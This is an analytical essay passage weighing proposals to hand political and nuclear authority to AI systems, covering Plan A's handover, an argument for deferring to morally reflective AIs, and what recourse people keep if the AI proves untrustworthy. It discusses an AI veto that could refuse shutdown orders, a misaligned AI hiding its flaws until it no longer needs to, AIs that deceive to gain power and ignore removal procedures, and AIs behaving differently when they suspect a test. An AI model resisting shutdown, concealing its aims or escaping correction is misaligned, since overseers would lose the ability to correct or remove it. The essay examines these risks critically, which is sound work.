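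Giving an AI a nuclear veto would require more than corrigibility. Suppose a president says that the AI guarding the missiles has malfunctioned and orders technicians to switch it off. The AI should allow this if the president is right, but prevent it if the president is planning a coup. An AI that obeys every shutdown order cannot protect against a rogue leader, but one that can refuse might also refuse a justified order. A government could require the legislature, the supreme court and a panel of engineers to agree before anyone disconnected the AI, and would then have to protect these bodies from manipulation by the AI.

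Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, is far from confident that all this would work. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he warned that a capable AI might realise it was misaligned and hide this until it no longer needed to, so people might discover the failure too late. He put the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopted Plan A, and its authors gave the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. The 15% covers every stage of the plan, not only the handover. The plan also allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, so 2040 is not a deadline.

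### Objections to Plan A

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agrees with much of the project's account of the danger but doubts its proposed solution. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) quotes his view that people and AIs working together on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. Soares thinks the honest conclusion may be that modern methods cannot safely produce superintelligence, and that people would be unlikely to accept it. If he is right, the pause could make governments more confident without making the transfer safer. He sees some value in trying the plan because it might produce warnings that persuade leaders to stop AI development altogether.

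The handover may also be too fast. Richard Ngo, who helped critique the scenario before its release, would prefer a slower handover, and Mowshowitz says the authors would too. A more basic disagreement is whether superintelligence is coming at all. Mowshowitz accepts that anyone who expects AI to remain an ordinary technology should oppose Plan A, because its restrictions would then be costly and unnecessary.

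*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has detailed arrangements for inspecting chips but no procedure for settling disputes between governments. In one episode, the American president and Xi Jinping threaten and shout at each other until they agree to ban a new training method. The handover would raise harder disputes, such as whether a contested election counts as a coup. The country with more bargaining power might decide them, and the AIs would then enforce its decision for a very long time.

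The same critique warns that governments could read almost everything that passes through AI, because nearly all AI would run on monitored computers. A co-author of the scenario replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. The co-author argued that public research and more competing AI companies would make abuse of power less likely than under the alternatives. This is a fair defence of Plan A as an improvement on an uncontrolled race, but a weaker defence of the handover, because being better than a race does not justify an arrangement that people may be unable to leave.

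### Morally reflective AIs

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further than Plan A, arguing in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, including moral ones. On this view, AI could be more virtuous than people, because developers can build it with moral aims, whereas evolution did not select for them. It could also be more intelligent and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. The essay favours AIs that change their values in response to good arguments, since nearly every past society did things that later generations found appalling, and ours probably does too.

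Bentham's Bulldog sets six preconditions for handing over most critical decisions:

- There is strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims, either from their conduct when they could misbehave or from examining how they work inside.
- They are good at philosophy and willing to change their minds, which professional philosophers could help to judge.
- They do not want to lock in whatever they currently value.
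- Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- They are intelligent enough for the decisions they receive, and vastly more capable than people before they receive most of them.
- They have made good decisions at lower stakes, such as running a company.

After the low-stakes tests, people would make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI. AI would decide alone only after that period. This order resembles the cautious one in its early stages and differs mainly in where it ends.

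The preconditions are sensible, but some are much harder to test than others. A company's accounts can show whether an AI manages money well, but not how it would behave once nobody could dismiss it. Philosophers could judge the quality of its arguments and still disagree about whether its conclusions were right. Evidence of alignment has to come from situations in which a deceptive AI believes it could get away with misbehaving, and these are difficult to create if the AI suspects a test.

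Bentham's Bulldog opposes leaving people with a veto and compares it to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The comparison works if everyone agrees on what counts as winning, as chess players do, but it is less convincing for a decision about how much freedom to give up for greater safety. A veto can also be useful to someone with worse judgement. A patient knows less than her surgeon, but her right to refuse protects her from a surgeon who wants something other than her recovery.

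The essay also answers the objection from legitimacy by arguing that representative democracy already hands power to others. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the value of democratic participation may lie in the quality of the decisions it produces. The essay adds that most future beings with interests may be digital minds, and human rule might exclude them. On that view, giving AIs political rights would extend democracy, but it would also transfer power quickly. If a country of 50 million human voters gave the vote to a million AIs, and their number doubled every year, AIs would outnumber human voters within six years. Whether this would be fair depends on whether these systems have interests of their own and whether each copy counts as a separate voter. Copying an AI is much easier than raising a person, so whoever could afford the most computers might win every election.

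Bentham's Bulldog suggests requiring leading models from different companies to agree before AI takes power, to prevent companies or governments from building AI that serves only themselves. If three models each had a 5% chance of approving a disastrous plan, and their mistakes were independent, all three would approve it in one case in 8,000. But if there were a 2% chance that similar training had given them all a flaw that made them approve it, they would all do so in at least one case in 50. Agreement between models is much weaker evidence that a plan is safe when companies have trained them on similar data or used one model to help build another.

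### If the AI proves untrustworthy

The three orders offer very different protection if people discover after the transfer that they trusted the wrong AI.

| Order | What the AI holds by then | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional powers last | Advice, case decisions and parts of rulemaking | Repeal its authority, go to court, replace the government and send the police |
| Plan A after the handover | Final say over nuclear weapons and other sovereign powers | Change policy, and ask the AI to give up the rest |
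| Handoff to reflective AIs | Most high-stakes decisions | Use a legal procedure to take power back, if the AIs obey it |

The answer depends on how the AI is untrustworthy. If it makes poor decisions but accepts correction, people could recover under any of the three. Bentham's Bulldog recommends a legal process for retaking control, comparable to a constitutional convention, at least if the handoff happens early. This process would be valuable if the AI had misjudged how to share out resources but still respected the law, but nearly useless if the AI had deceived people to gain power, because it could then ignore the result.

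Plan A has stronger protection before the handover than after it. China and America each place their new data centres where the other could easily seize them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia, so that each would destroy its own computers if the deal collapsed. This protects against a government breaking the deal, but it would help against an untrustworthy AI only if people still controlled the explosives, the soldiers and the communications between them, and Plan A would hand over some of that control along with sovereignty. People would therefore need to find almost every serious fault before 2040, and Kokotajlo's warning about concealed failures is a reason to doubt that they could.

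Delegating constitutional powers last offers the best protection against a deceptive AI, but that protection is not guaranteed. A parliament can repeal an AI system's authority and then find that no officials are left to do the system's work. Judges and legislators who accept whatever their AI assistants recommend may never think of using the powers they kept. This order also leaves nuclear weapons with human leaders, so it does not reduce the danger that Plan A is meant to remove. A government could reduce that danger now, without first solving alignment, by requiring several people to approve a launch.

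Whether "last" should mean "never" depends largely on the reason for waiting. If the worry is that AI may be unreliable, better evidence could eventually resolve it, though the wait might be very long. *Pause at Least After Unipolarity* (2026) argues for stopping AI development for what could be centuries, which still leaves a later transfer possible. If people have a right to take part in governing themselves, as Danaher's argument implies, no test of an AI's reliability can settle whether to transfer power. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people could not keep control forever over far more capable AIs without extraordinary coordination, and that permanent human rule could lock in our moral mistakes. But an early transfer to the wrong AI could lock in worse ones, and people who wait can still change their minds. A middle position would eventually allow AI particular constitutional powers,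 such as the power to block a nuclear launch, but never the power to block its own removal. This would still require designing a removal procedure that a dictator could not use.
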